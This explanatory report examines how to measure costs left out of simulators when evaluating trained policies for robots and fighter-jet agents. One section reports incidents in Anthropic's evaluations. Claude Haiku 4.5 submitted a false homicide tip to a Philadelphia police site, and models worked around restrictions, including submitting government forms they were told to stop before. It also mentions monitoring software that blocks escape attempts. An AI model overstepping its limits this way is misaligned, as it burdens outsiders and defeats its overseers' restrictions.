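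Some of the follow-up measures dealt with the model's surroundings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for attempts to escape a test or for unexpected internet access. The software blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. This should prevent harm but, as with the safety systems on the X-62A, it makes a clean record afterwards harder to interpret.

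Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests. In tests run inside its own protective software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of outside systems. Dividing the number of incidents by the 481 million transcripts in The Next Web's headline doesn't give a useful failure rate, because models may have had no opportunity to do harm in most of those transcripts.

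### A false tip about a murder

In another case, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carrying them out. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the page's form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

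Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably wasted little of their time. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" and pointed out that such cases involve real victims and grieving families.

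One possible reason for the delay is that a false tip looks like any other completed form. If the evaluator scores only whether Claude completed the task, it may count the harmful run as a success.

Anthropic published the case on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In another incident that Anderson describes, a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website, but it submitted them. Anthropic wrote that in most of its cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

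The suspension went further than the damage alone required, but it makes sense because the same behaviour could have been much more harmful on another page. For example, a convincing tip that named an innocent person could have led detectives to investigate them. The small harm from this one tip is therefore a poor estimate of the expected harm from letting a model submit forms on random websites.

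The published explanation of the Philadelphia tip is that Anthropic had a model invent things to do on live pages and then do them, and the tip was one of the results. The news accounts mention no false assurance that the website was a simulation, unlike in the cyberattack tests. Claude may still have treated an "example task" as practice, but that is a guess. A careful person given the same job would probably have skipped the murder page, or filled in the form without sending it.

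The tip meets two parts of the three-part test for carry-over: it burdened outsiders, and it happened on a real system. Evidence is missing for the third part, that training without this burden encouraged the behaviour. Claude might, for instance, have learned to use websites by practising on copies, where completing a form earned reward and submitting a false one harmed nobody. Anthropic doesn't make that claim in its explanation of the incident, and a badly designed task could have led a model trained differently to submit the same tip. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would have to give the same task to two versions of the model, one trained with a penalty for false submissions and one without.

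## How can a left-out cost be measured in a trained policy?

An evaluator can often measure a missing cost without retraining the policy, by recording what it does in the simulator and calculating the cost afterwards. This works for motor heat, fatigue, fuel and impacts, although the results are usually better for comparing two policies than for predicting when a part will break. It works poorly for harm to bystanders and hardly at all for escalation.

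The procedure below combines methods that researchers have mostly used separately.

| Step | What the evaluator does | What the step can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List | Collects costs from sources outside the simulator | Costs that no source mentions |
| 2. Record and compute | Logs states and actions, then applies a formula for each cost | Costs that depend on things the simulator doesn't contain |
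| 3. Compare | Sets the policy against a reference policy with equal task success | Costs that both policies incur equally |
| 4. Vary the price | Finds the price at which the preferred policy changes | Costs with no agreed unit |
| 5. Change simulators | Reruns the policy in a simulator that includes the cost | Errors that both simulators share |
| 6. Search | Looks for the conditions in which the cost is highest | Conditions outside the search range |
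| 7. Watch | Shows the runs to people who do the job | Damage too small or slow to see |

### Where the list comes from

A simulator's variables reflect what its designers thought of, so the list of costs has to come from elsewhere. Maintenance limits are a good start. In a report for Australia's defence research organisation, Molent describes how engineers set the maximum service life of an airframe part. They estimate how long a crack takes to grow from a tiny natural flaw to a dangerous size, then apply a safety factor based on judgement. An evaluator can learn from such a limit that crack growth is a cost, and can measure it as the share of the service life used up.

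Incident records reveal costs that a general checklist would probably omit. Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, trained a humanoid robot to jump up to monkey bars, swing along them and jump down. When the policy was trained without a battery model, the jump drew so much current that the robot's power failed. The team also had to limit the total torque in each limb to protect the cables.

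Operating rules and law also point to costs that fall on other people. The 500-foot separation rule would have put near misses on the list for the 2020 dogfights, and rules of engagement prohibit strikes on certain places. The evaluator should also ask mechanics, operators and people who might be harmed what they would worry about, preferably before anyone has seen the policy's results. For each cost, the list should state who bears it, its unit, any limit and the variables needed to calculate it.

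### Motor heat

The log should record every physics step, not only the steps at which the policy acts. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, the test simulator updated its physics 200 times a second, while the policy acted 50 times a second. A log kept at the policy's rate would have missed three out of every four physics steps, and perhaps the peak of an impact.

For motor heat, Ongan and colleagues use a *leaky integrator*, a running total that rises with load and drains away over time. Each of the robot's weaker joints has a number I between 0 and 1 that stands for the temperature of its motor winding:

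Iₜ₊₁ = clip( Iₜ + Δt · (ρₜ / T_ch − Iₜ / T_leak), 0, 1 ), where ρₜ = |τₜ| / τ_stall

Here τₜ is the joint's torque, τ_stall is a reference torque of 40 newton metres and Δt is the simulator's time step. T_ch (1 second) sets how fast the load charges the integrator, and T_leak (5 seconds) sets how fast the charge drains. The clip function keeps I between 0 and 1. Ongan and colleagues estimated the parameters from real motor failures.

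Under a constant load, I stops changing when charging and draining balance, which happens when ρ / T_ch = I / T_leak. The integrator therefore settles at

I∞ = ρ · T_leak / T_ch = 5ρ

This reaches the maximum of 1 when ρ = 0.2, or 8 newton metres. Any heavier sustained load takes I to 1 faster. From a cold start, I reaches 1 in about 2.6 seconds at half the reference torque and 1.1 seconds at the full torque. At exactly ρ = 0.2, I approaches 1 gradually and reaches 0.95 after 15 seconds.

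Because this formula caps values at 1, a joint holding 10 newton metres and one holding 30 both end with the same value. An evaluator should remove the cap, or record how long each joint spends at it, to distinguish them.

The formula is also a rough proxy because it rises in proportion to torque, while real heating grows with torque squared. If one joint holds 6 newton metres steadily and another switches rapidly between 12 and zero, I settles near 0.75 for both, but the second joint's winding produces twice as much heat. The effect of a load on the integrator also fades within seconds, whereas the walking robots described earlier overheated over several minutes. The integrator therefore suits short, violent tasks such as monkey bars, and the ordinary heating equation suits walking. *Physical AI* gives the general rule that a proxy's agreement with reality holds only for the policies and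 conditions in which it was measured.

In *SwingBot*, Xiong, Zhai and colleagues (2026) logged the torque of every joint of a second monkey-bar robot in simulation and found many joints close to their limits. They used the logs to decide how to limit the robot's commands. Under normal conditions, the real robot completed 26 of 28 single swings but only three of five runs of eight swings. Failures in long runs generally came after several swings, when the shoulder motors had heated up and lost torque. A heat calculation on the same logs might have warned the team about the shoulders before the first real run.

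### Airframe fatigue

To calculate fatigue, the evaluator needs the number and size of the load swings. The load on a fighter rises and falls irregularly, so engineers use *rainflow counting* to break the record into cycles. *Online estimation of driving events and fatigue damage on vehicles* (2016) uses a definition that is easy to apply. For each peak, the evaluator looks backwards and forwards until the load rises above that peak or the record ends, and notes the lowest load on each side. The peak and the higher of these two lows make one cycle, and the difference between them is its range.

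If an aircraft's load factor goes from 1 g to 7 g, down to 3 g, up to 5 g and back to 1 g, the method finds one large cycle with a small one inside it. The large cycle peaks at 7 g and has a range of 6 g, because the load falls to 1 g on both sides. The small cycle peaks at 5 g and has a range of 2 g, measured from the higher of its two lows, 3 g and 1 g. Counting each rise and each fall as half a cycle would split up the large swing and lower the estimated damage by about 30% at a fatigue exponent of 4.

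*Miner's rule* then adds up the damage:

D = Σᵢ nᵢ / Nᵢ, where Nᵢ = a · Sᵢ⁻ᵇ

Here nᵢ is the number of cycles with range Sᵢ, and Nᵢ is the number of such cycles that would break the part. The constants a and b come from tests of the material, and b is the fatigue exponent. The rule predicts failure when D reaches 1.

Now suppose that two agents win equally often and make the same number of hard turns. One peaks at 9 g in every turn and the other at 7 g, and the load returns to zero between turns. If stress is proportional to load factor, the constant a and the number of turns cancel out:

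D₉ / D₇ = (9 / 7)ᵇ

With an exponent of 4, the first agent does 2.7 times as much damage as the second. The next table shows how this ratio changes with the exponent. Its last column assumes that the load returns to 1 g between turns, as in level flight, so the load ranges are 8 g and 6 g.

| Exponent | Where engineers use it | Damage ratio, from 0 g | Damage ratio, from 1 g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.905 | F-16 lower wing, air-to-air flying | 2.1 | 2.3 |
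| 3.62 | F-16 lower wing, mixed flying | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | Steel | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 | Vehicle parts where starting a crack takes most of the life | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| 10 | Composites | 12.3 | 17.8 |

The two F-16 values come from AFGROW's *Power Law Descriptions*, part of a handbook on designing aircraft to tolerate cracks. The values for steel and composites are standard in fatigue work on wind turbines. The air-to-air value best suits a dogfighting F-16 and gives a ratio of about 2.1. If the 7 g agent wore out a wing in 8,000 hours, the F-16's design life, the 9 g agent would wear one out in about 3,900. With an exponent of 10, the 9 g agent's wing would last 650 hours.

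According to AFGROW, the exponent depends on the material, the part and the kind of flying, so a value from ground attack shouldn't be used for air combat. Its values also describe crack growth over a whole pattern of flights, so applying them to single turns is an approximation. The ratio of about 2 is still plausible. *The Lead Crack Concept 30 Years On* (Molent, Barter and Wanhill, 2023) lists a "cubic rule" among the tools for predicting cracks in airframes, and an exponent of 3 also gives 2.1. Flying style has an effect of similar size in AFGROW's equations for an older fighter, the F-4. At the same stress intensity (a measure that combines stress and crack length), cracks in its lower wing grow about three times as fast in severe use as in mild use.

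Load factor is only a proxy for stress, because the lift on the wing is the load factor times the aircraft's weight. An aircraft that has become 22% lighter by burning fuel and firing missiles needs about as much lift at 9 g as it did at 7 g when fully loaded. The evaluator should therefore log weight too.

Miner's rule also ignores the order of the loads, which can matter significantly, according to *Fatigue Estimation Methods Comparison for Wind Turbine Control* (2014). A rare, very high load can slow a crack down, and Molent and colleagues usually see this when the load is more than 1.2 times the normal peak. Since 9 g is about 1.3 times 7 g, an agent that nearly always peaked at 7 g and very occasionally at 9 g might do less damage than the rule predicts. But a single high load can also break a badly cracked part, so the 9 g turns still wouldn't be safe.

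### Fuel

Fuel used is the flow rate ṁ, in kilograms per second, added up over time:

F = ∫ ṁ(t) dt ≈ Σₜ ṁₜ Δt

If the simulator tracks the fuel level, the evaluator can subtract the final level from the starting level. Otherwise, the evaluator can calculate the fuel burned from an engine table that lists fuel flow for each combination of throttle, speed and altitude. The recording usually stops when the fight ends, so the evaluator should add the fuel needed to fly home. An agent that burns 100 kg less in the fight but ends it much farther from base may need more fuel overall.

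### Falls and impacts

For falls, the damage comes mostly from peaks. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFall*, trained a policy that takes over when a Unitree G1 humanoid is about to fall. They recorded the highest value of several quantities in each fall, including these:

F_contact = maxₜ,ᵢ ‖fᵢ(t)‖ and R_torque = maxₜ,ⱼ |τⱼ(t)| / τ̄ⱼ

Here fᵢ is the force on body part i, τⱼ is the torque on joint j, and τ̄ⱼ is the maximum torque that joint's motor is designed for. The team calculated a similar peak for the forces inside the joints. They also recorded the largest impulse (force multiplied by time) in a single simulation step, and hits on fragile parts such as the head and hands. The table gives results from more than 5,000 simulated falls.

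| What the robot does | Peak contact force (N) | Peak impulse (N·s) | Hits on fragile parts | Peak torque as a multiple of the design limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps trying to walk | 4,036 | 426 | 99% | 12.45 |
| Holds a standing pose | 3,132 | 260 | 82% | 6.44 |
| Lets the motors damp the motion | 3,138 | 220 | 56% | 5.73 |
| Follows an early protective policy | 2,768 | 370 | 43% | 7.09 |
| Follows the final protective policy | 1,279 | 181 | 0.7% | 2.47 |

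No single metric is enough to measure a left-out cost. Holding a pose and damping the motion produce almost the same contact force, but holding a pose causes impacts on fragile parts much more often. The early protective policy lands with less force than damping but with more impulse and joint torque.

The only impact measurement on the real robot was impulse over a tenth of a second. It was 22% lower with the final policy than with damping, while the simulated contact force had been 59% lower. The real result confirms only the direction of the simulated change, although Meng and colleagues describe it as matching the simulation. A softer landing still has to stop the robot's momentum but does so over a longer time, so the peak force can drop much more than the impulse. Checking the 59% figure would require measuring force on the real robot.

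An evaluator also needs to know how often an ordinary walking policy falls. Its damage per hour is the number of falls per hour times the average damage per fall, so a policy that falls gently but constantly may do more damage than one that falls harder but less often.

### Comparing policies that succeed equally often

A low cost means little if the policy achieves nothing. The walking score from the audit of learned simulators guards against this by rating how closely the robot follows its commands at each time step:

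exp( −[ ‖v − c‖² + (ω − c_ω)² ] / 0.25 )

The robot's velocity is v, its turning rate is ω, and c and c_ω are the commanded values. Steps after a fall score zero. A good walking policy averaged 0.942, and standing still averaged 0.069. An evaluator can use a score like this to find policies that do the task equally well, then compare their costs from the same starting positions.

*Load constrained wind farm flow control through multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Åstrand, Nilsen and colleagues, 2026) compares learned policies with a reference in this way, though not at equal success. In simulations of three turbines in a row, the learned policies turned turbines slightly away from the wind to steer their wakes off the ones behind, while the reference controller maximised each turbine's own power. Policies rewarded only for power produced more of it than the reference, but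 they increased the fatigue load on the blades of a downstream turbine. The load on the front turbine fell, so an average over the whole farm would have hidden part of the problem, which is a reason to compare costs part by part. Because these policies also produced more power, the extra fatigue may have been worth it.

*Prolonging Tool Life* compares policies whose task success is closer to equal. A simulated robot arm used four differently shaped tools to push a 2 kg cylinder to a target. After each episode, the researchers calculated the stress throughout the tool, counted the stress cycles and applied Miner's rule to estimate the remaining life of each small element. They took the shortest of these as the tool's remaining life. A policy trained only on the task and one trained to spare the tool left the cylinder about equally close to the target, but the estimated tool life was 1.3 to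 8 times as long with the tool-sparing policy, depending on the tool. The researchers then ran policies on a real arm until the tools broke, and the tools again lasted longer with the tool-sparing policy.

The same study tested torque as a proxy. A policy trained to minimise torque at the end of the arm sometimes pressed with a part of the tool where torque was low but internal stress was highest. An evaluator who logged only torque would have considered the policy gentle.

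The comparison should include successful and failed runs, with separate results for each. Failed runs can accumulate less of the left-out cost because they end early, but excluding them would also exclude the crashes.

From each policy's left-out cost and score, the evaluator can calculate the break-even value, the number of points per unit of damage at which the preferred policy changes. For the two agents that win equally often, it is zero, so anybody who cares about the wing at all should prefer the 7 g agent. Suppose instead that the 9 g agent wins 2 percentage points more often. If the 7 g agent's damage is one unit, the 9 g agent does 1.1 units more with the air-to-air exponent, and the break-even value is about 1.9 points per unit. With an exponent of 10, it drops to about 0.2. If the fleet's owner values avoiding a unit of damage at 5 points, the 7 g agent is the better choice with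 either exponent. If the owner values it at 1 point, the choice depends on the exponent, and the evaluator needs a better estimate of it before recommending either agent.

### Rerunning the policy in a second simulator

Calculating a cost from a recording assumes that the cost wouldn't have changed what happened. That is reasonable for fatigue in a short fight, but a hot motor loses torque, which changes how the robot moves. The evaluator then has to rerun the policy in a simulator that includes the torque loss.

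*UniLab* (2026) moved policies in both directions between two physics engines and, sensibly, compared how each measure changed, because the absolute rewards weren't comparable. The robot's average joint-position error changed by at most 3 mm for a dance and 19 mm for a flip off a wall. The reference policy should be transferred between simulators too. If both policies do equally badly in the new simulator, it may just be harder, but if only the trained policy gets worse, that policy probably depended on something in the old simulator.

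Developers already use such reruns to look for policies that depend on one simulator's quirks, as *E2E-Fly* (2026) does for small drones. But a second physics engine doesn't help detect wear if neither engine models it, and the matching results can be mistaken for confirmation.

The second simulator can also be wrong, making a policy look better or worse than it is. Ongan and colleagues' monkey-bar policy completed the full sequence in 70% to 90% of runs in a second simulator, depending on the height of the bars, and in 14 of 15 runs on the real robot. The real bars were closer together, which may have helped. The evaluator should therefore set up the second simulator before seeing how the policy does in it, because they may otherwise be tempted to keep adjusting the friction until the policy looks fine. In the audit, the author used recorded walking to choose one of 108 combinations of four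 physical constants, and fixed them before testing any policy.

### Searching for the worst cases

Average costs can hide rare, expensive runs. In the SafeFall tests, the standard deviation of the peak contact force was 1,008 newtons, against an average of 1,279, so a typical fall says little about a bad one. The evaluator can search for the bad ones directly:

x* = argmax C(π, x), over all conditions x in a plausible set X

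The conditions x might include the payload, the weather, the starting position and the opponent's tactics. A simple search runs the policy under many random conditions, keeps those with the highest cost, varies them slightly and repeats. It should examine successful runs separately, because the success rate doesn't show their cost. Meng and colleagues provide a good example of how to choose X. They used work with real robots to identify six causes of falls, such as slipping, tripping and delayed commands, and combined up to three at a time.

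The search should include conditions that the policy never met in training. Åstrand and colleagues trained one set of wind-farm agents to keep the increase in fatigue load below 10%, but the agents exceeded that limit in a single test with new turbulence. The fatigue estimate used in training was also averaged over ten minutes, which can hide the effect of quick changes in a turbine's direction. Åstrand and colleagues suggest using rainflow counting for evaluation instead. Evaluating with a different measure from the one used in training is good practice for any cost, because a policy may have learned to exploit errors in its training proxy.

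The search is itself a form of optimisation, so it may find bugs in the simulator rather than real dangers. The evaluator should replay the highest-cost cases in the second simulator before reporting them. A real worst case shows how large the cost can be, but estimating how often it would occur requires a separate sample of realistic conditions.

### Asking practitioners, and checking their answers

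People who do the job can notice costs that nobody thought to calculate, as pilots did with Shield AI's agent. Reviewers should watch the trained policy and the reference policy in random order, without knowing which is which. They should say what bothers them before they see the list of costs, because after seeing it they may look only for the problems on it.

To check how reliable their scores are, the evaluator can have two or more reviewers score the same runs independently. Simple agreement can mislead when problems are rare. Suppose that two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 runs as dangerous, and they agree on 90 of the 100. If they had flagged runs at random, they would have agreed on 82 anyway. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

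κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each reviewer confirms only half of the other's flags, which is much less reassuring than 90%.

The evaluator can also show some runs twice to see whether reviewers judge them the same way both times, and mix in runs with known faults to see whether reviewers notice them. High agreement among reviewers doesn't prove that they are right, since pilots from the same school may miss the same problems. Reviewers also can't see some kinds of damage on video, such as a growing fatigue crack.

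### When the simulator contains no people

Every formula so far needs a recorded quantity, such as torque or load factor. If a combat simulator contains no civilians, its recordings can't show whether a missile would have hit any.

The evaluator can partly fill this gap by placing the recorded impacts on a real population map. A rough estimate of the number of people in danger is

H ≈ Σₖ d(xₖ) · Aₖ

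where d(xₖ) is the population density at the point where weapon k lands, and Aₖ is the area in which it could kill or injure someone. This is enough to show that one policy drops its weapons over a town and another over open country. But people flee, shelter or gather in unexpected places during a war, and the formula leaves out later harm, such as deaths after a strike on a water plant. It also can't show how the policy would behave if it could see the civilians.

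Escalation is even harder to measure, because the harm depends on what the other side's leaders conclude and do next, and a recording of an air battle doesn't include them. A second simulator could include them, but its designers would have to invent the leaders' politics, with almost no data to check the invention against.

Experts can still help, mainly by identifying actions that deserve attention. They might flag a strike near a nuclear base, or a radar attack that the other side could mistake for the start of an invasion. They can also rank two policies by how alarming each would look to an opponent. Such rankings are more trustworthy than a single escalation score like Rivera and colleagues', which depends heavily on its weights. Where experts disagree, the evaluator should report the disagreement rather than average their judgments, because it may reflect real uncertainty about how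 an opponent would react.

### Costs that nobody listed

The first six steps measure only the costs on the list, though they occasionally reveal others. To look for more unlisted costs, an evaluator can check where the trained policy goes that the reference policy doesn't. Laidlaw and colleagues measure how far the states a policy visits diverge from those of a reference policy, which requires no list of costs. The evaluator can then show the most unusual stretches of behaviour to practitioners. The car that stopped indefinitely on a highway ramp in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation would have stood out immediately.

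Unusual behaviour may also be an improvement, and the distance alone can't show whether it is better or harmful. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compared three policies in four small grid-world tasks: a safe starting policy, one that exploited a faulty reward and one trained on the true reward. In many cases, no penalty for departing from the safe policy ranked the policy trained on the true reward above both others. Divergence from a reference is therefore useful for deciding what to inspect, but not as a measure of harm.

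An organisation can also test its own evaluators. One team trains several policies, each with a different known cost removed from the reward, and a second team tries to identify the missing costs without being told what they are. If the second team finds seven out of ten, the organisation can estimate that its evaluations overlook roughly three in ten left-out costs. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the first team can remove only costs it already knows about. Other costs will be discovered only in use, as happened when the footballing robots' weak knee gears broke.

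## How many real trials are enough?

The number of real trials needed depends on which cost is being tested. A few instrumented runs can show that a gait overheats a motor or that an agent loads a wing too heavily. To rule out a collision rate of one in a hundred flights, a team needs about 300 flights without a collision. No number of safe trials is enough to rule out escalation.

A real trial incurs every cost of a policy's behaviour, including those nobody listed, but somebody still has to notice or measure them. Real trials are also slow and sometimes dangerous, so teams usually work up to them in stages.

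### What each stage can reveal

| Stage | What is real | Missing costs that can first become visible |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-fidelity simulation | Nothing | Heat, fatigue and fuel use, if someone has modelled them |
| Hardware in the loop | One or more components | Overheating, current surges and wear in those components |
| Supervised trials | The whole machine, with protection | Broken parts, structural loads, discomfort, near misses |
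| Wider use | Many machines in ordinary service | Slow wear across the machine, rare accidents, harm to outsiders |

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real component to the simulator, which supplies the signals or loads the component would meet in use. For example, they can mount a knee motor and its gears on a bench and make them repeat the torques from a simulated walk. A bench can run day and night, so at two footfalls a second it would load the gears ten million times in about 58 days. But the bench reproduces only the loads the simulator calculated. If the simulated footfalls are too soft, the gears will last longer on the bench than in the robot.

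Supervised trials also test how parts affect each other. A motor that stays cool on an open bench may overheat inside a closed body, as the hip motors of the wheeled quadruped did. When a team moves to wider use, it can start with a few machines, inspect their parts early and give outsiders a way to report harm.

The US Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) is a manual on simulations that stand in for live weapons tests. It prescribes a similar progression from components to whole systems. At each level, teams predict a result, test it live and refine the simulation. They may not validate a simulation with the data they used to build or fit it. The same cycle would work for missing costs if teams wrote down a prediction for each cost before the trial. A knee that ran 20 °C hotter than predicted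 would then be a warning, even if the robot finished its walk.

### From zero events to an upper limit

Suppose that a harmful event, such as a collision, has the same probability p in every trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

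The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials, all without the event | 95% upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 27 | 10.5% | 11% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Six clean trials therefore can't rule out a policy that fails more than one time in three. (The limit doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. It means that a policy with a higher rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time.)

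One collision in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the team would need about 470 trials in total, with no second collision, to bring it back to 1%. To show that an accident happens less than once in 100,000 flights, the team would need 300,000 flights without one. Few aircraft programmes could fly that many before deployment, so most have to rely partly on simulation or on measurements that give warning before an accident.

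### Why 27 flights may not be 27 trials

The 10.5% limit wouldn't apply to the X-62A's 27 intercepts even if all of them had been clean. They took place over eight flights of one aircraft, so intercepts on the same flight shared the weather, crew and sensor state. If all the intercepts on a flight went right or wrong together, the team would have only eight independent trials, and the limit would be 31%. The true figure is probably between the two, but the published record doesn't show where.

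Updates to the policy reduce the count further, because the formula assumes one fixed policy and each update creates a new one. If engineers updated an agent after every nine intercepts, the final version would have nine clean trials of its own and a limit of 28%. The earlier flights would still be informative if the change was small, but the formula doesn't give their weight.

If a safety pilot takes over to prevent a collision, a record with no accidents gives an upper bound only on the accident rate of the agent and pilot together. To judge the agent alone, the team should count each safety takeover as a possible accident, then use the recorded positions and speeds to estimate what would have happened without it.

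The trials also have to resemble the intended use. Teams sensibly begin with easy manoeuvres, but a hundred easy intercepts are little evidence of how a policy will perform against an opponent who turns unexpectedly.

Retesting also raises the chance that an unsafe policy will pass. A team that finds a fault will normally update the policy and test again until a version passes. If each test has a 5% chance of passing an unsafe version, the chance that at least one of ten unsafe versions passes is about 40%, so a 5% limit on each test doesn't keep the risk to 5% over the life of the system.

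### Costs that never appear as events

Counting events works for collisions, which either happen or don't, but it fails for fatigue. If an agent used up an F-16's wing at twice the normal rate, ten hours of flying would consume 0.25% of the 8,000-hour design life instead of 0.125%, and the wing would be intact in both cases.

Strain sensors could reveal the difference in a few flights. In an invented example, six flights show an average damage rate 2.1 times that of the reference policy, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between flights. The 95% confidence interval is

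2.1 ± 2.57 × 0.3 / √6, or about 1.8 to 2.4

where 2.57 is the standard multiplier for six measurements. The same six flights that leave a 39% limit on collisions are enough to show that the agent wears out the wing faster. The interval covers only the variation between flights, however, so an error in the sensors or in the fatigue exponent could still shift the whole result.

After deployment, the operator should keep a running total of damage for each aircraft and inspect the wing when the total reaches a set level. Updating the policy restarts the count of clean trials, but the damage total should carry over because the wing still has the damage from every earlier version. The operator should keep a similar total for gear wear, and check for heat by taking temperature readings over runs long enough for the motors to warm up.

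Neither method works for escalation. Testing how a foreign government responds to an aggressive agent would require a real crisis. A thousand peaceful flights don't put an upper bound on the risk of war either, because they gave the agent no opportunity to start one.

### A guarantee that survives updates

Tangri and Calliess address repeated updates with Dejavu, a method published in November 2026. A baseline policy, already known to be safe, keeps running in the real system. Engineers train a candidate policy in simulation and use recordings of the baseline to estimate the candidate's real cost. They deploy the candidate only if the estimate is safely below a limit, ℓ. The deployed candidate then becomes the new baseline.

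The estimate relies on *importance weighting*. Suppose that the baseline makes a hard turn 20% of the time, the candidate would do so 30% of the time, and each hard turn costs 1. Each recorded hard turn then gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, which raises the average cost from the baseline's 0.2 to the candidate's 0.3. Over a longer run τ, the weights multiply:

X(τ) = Σₜ γᵗ wₜ cₜ, where wₜ = Πᵢ₌₀ᵗ π̃(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

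Here cₜ is the recorded cost at step t, π̃ is the candidate and π is the baseline. The method caps wₜ so that a few unusual runs can't dominate the average. It can't assess an action the baseline never takes, because no recording contains it. It therefore suits gradual changes better than a completely new way of fighting or walking.

To decide when the evidence is sufficient, the method treats the test as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets before each recorded run that its weighted cost will be below the limit:

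Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ × (1 + λₙ(m − Yₙ))

Yₙ is the weighted cost of run n, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and m is the limit on the same scale, slightly reduced to allow for costs after the recording ends. The size of the bet is λₙ. If the candidate's average cost were above the limit, the probability that the gambler's capital ever reached 1/α would be at most α. With α = 5%, the candidate passes when the capital reaches 20. The bound holds however many runs are made, so engineers can check after every batch and stop as soon as the candidate passes.

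For a lifetime guarantee, the method divides a fixed total α among all future tests. In the simplest version, the tests receive 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on of the total, shares that never add up to more than 1. Dejavu saves data by reusing recordings after it rejects a candidate, and by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. The guarantee is

P(any deployed policy ever has an expected cost above ℓ) ≤ α₀ + α

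where α₀ is the allowed chance that the very first policy was unsafe. In the experiments these were 2.5% and 7.5%, so the total risk was at most 10% over an unlimited number of updates. That is a much stronger promise than a separate 5% for each update. But it concerns the expected cost, so a policy that satisfies it can still have some very costly runs.

The guarantee requires several conditions:

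- The cost at each step has a known maximum.
- The weights never exceed their cap.
- The first policy is safe, either by design or because the team has tested it directly.
- Engineers don't use the current baseline's real recordings to train or choose the candidate. If they fix a fault they saw in those recordings, they need fresh ones for the test.
- Runs are independent, start from the same range of situations and take place in a system whose physics doesn't change. A robot whose gears are wearing out violates this condition.

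### Why optimism costs data

The amount of real data depends on the *slack*, s, which is roughly the gap between the limit and the candidate's real expected cost. Tangri and Calliess prove that the expected number of runs needed to pass is at least

2 ln(1/α) × Γ / s

where Γ is roughly the highest weighted cost a run could have, minus the limit. The logarithm is the same one that gives the rule of three its 3. Highly variable costs can push the requirement higher still, in proportion to 1/s².

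In their simulated running task, the limit was 5 and Γ is about 267. If the simulator is accurate, a candidate with a simulated cost of 3 has a slack of 2, and at α = 5% the test needs at least 800 real runs on average. If the simulator is optimistic and the real cost is 4, the slack halves and the minimum doubles to 1,600. If the real cost is above 5, the candidate should fail however much data the team collects. If the simulator is pessimistic and the real cost is 2, the minimum falls to about 530.

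A simulator that underestimates costs wastes data but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the decision to deploy depends on costs recorded in reality. Engineers can compensate by setting a stricter cost limit in the simulator than in the real system.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three tasks: a cheetah-like robot with a speed limit, a vehicle avoiding hazard areas and a walk across a frozen lake. In each, they made the training simulator deliberately optimistic. Across 20 random seeds, Dejavu kept its failure rate within the guaranteed limit on every task. It also earned more reward than the other two safe methods, one of which barely improved its policy. A method that trained directly in the "real" system earned the most reward but often deployed policies that exceeded the cost limit.

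The "real" systems were also simulators, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with faulty sensors or worn parts. Another weakness is that the weights reached their cap. The method tracks how much of the total weight remains after capping, and on the running task the average was only 80%. Capping underestimates a candidate's cost, so the proof didn't strictly apply to that task, even though the results were good.

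Dejavu used about 9.6 million real steps per seed on the running task, or roughly 9,600 runs. A crewed fighter couldn't feasibly make that many runs, but a fleet already in service could. A hundred delivery robots each making 16 trips a day would record 1,600 runs daily without extra risk.

The guarantee covers only a cost that someone has defined and can measure. The test can reject a gait that destroys the gears, even when the simulator has no wear model, if engineers define gear wear as a cost and sensors record it at each step. Without that definition, a policy can pass every test while ruining the gears. The definition must also give enough weight to costs that build up slowly. The experiments discounted later costs so steeply that one incurred 500 steps into a run counted for less than 1% of its value, which would hide most of the wear in a long walk.

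### What approving bodies require of simulations

US military rules require a good deal of evidence about a simulation, but not a list of every cost it omits. The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) requires officials to approve each simulation for a specific intended use, so approval for predicting who wins a dogfight would not extend to predicting how long the wings last. The minimum paperwork covers the simulation's limitations, assumptions and risks.

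The Department of Defense manual on simulations for operational testing comes closest to requiring such a list. It requires plans to describe any missing parameters that "may significantly influence" the simulation's results. That requirement could miss the costs that matter here. Adding a fatigue model might not change who wins a simulated five-minute fight, so a team could reasonably conclude that leaving it out doesn't influence the result. But the omission would matter if the team also had to report airframe life.

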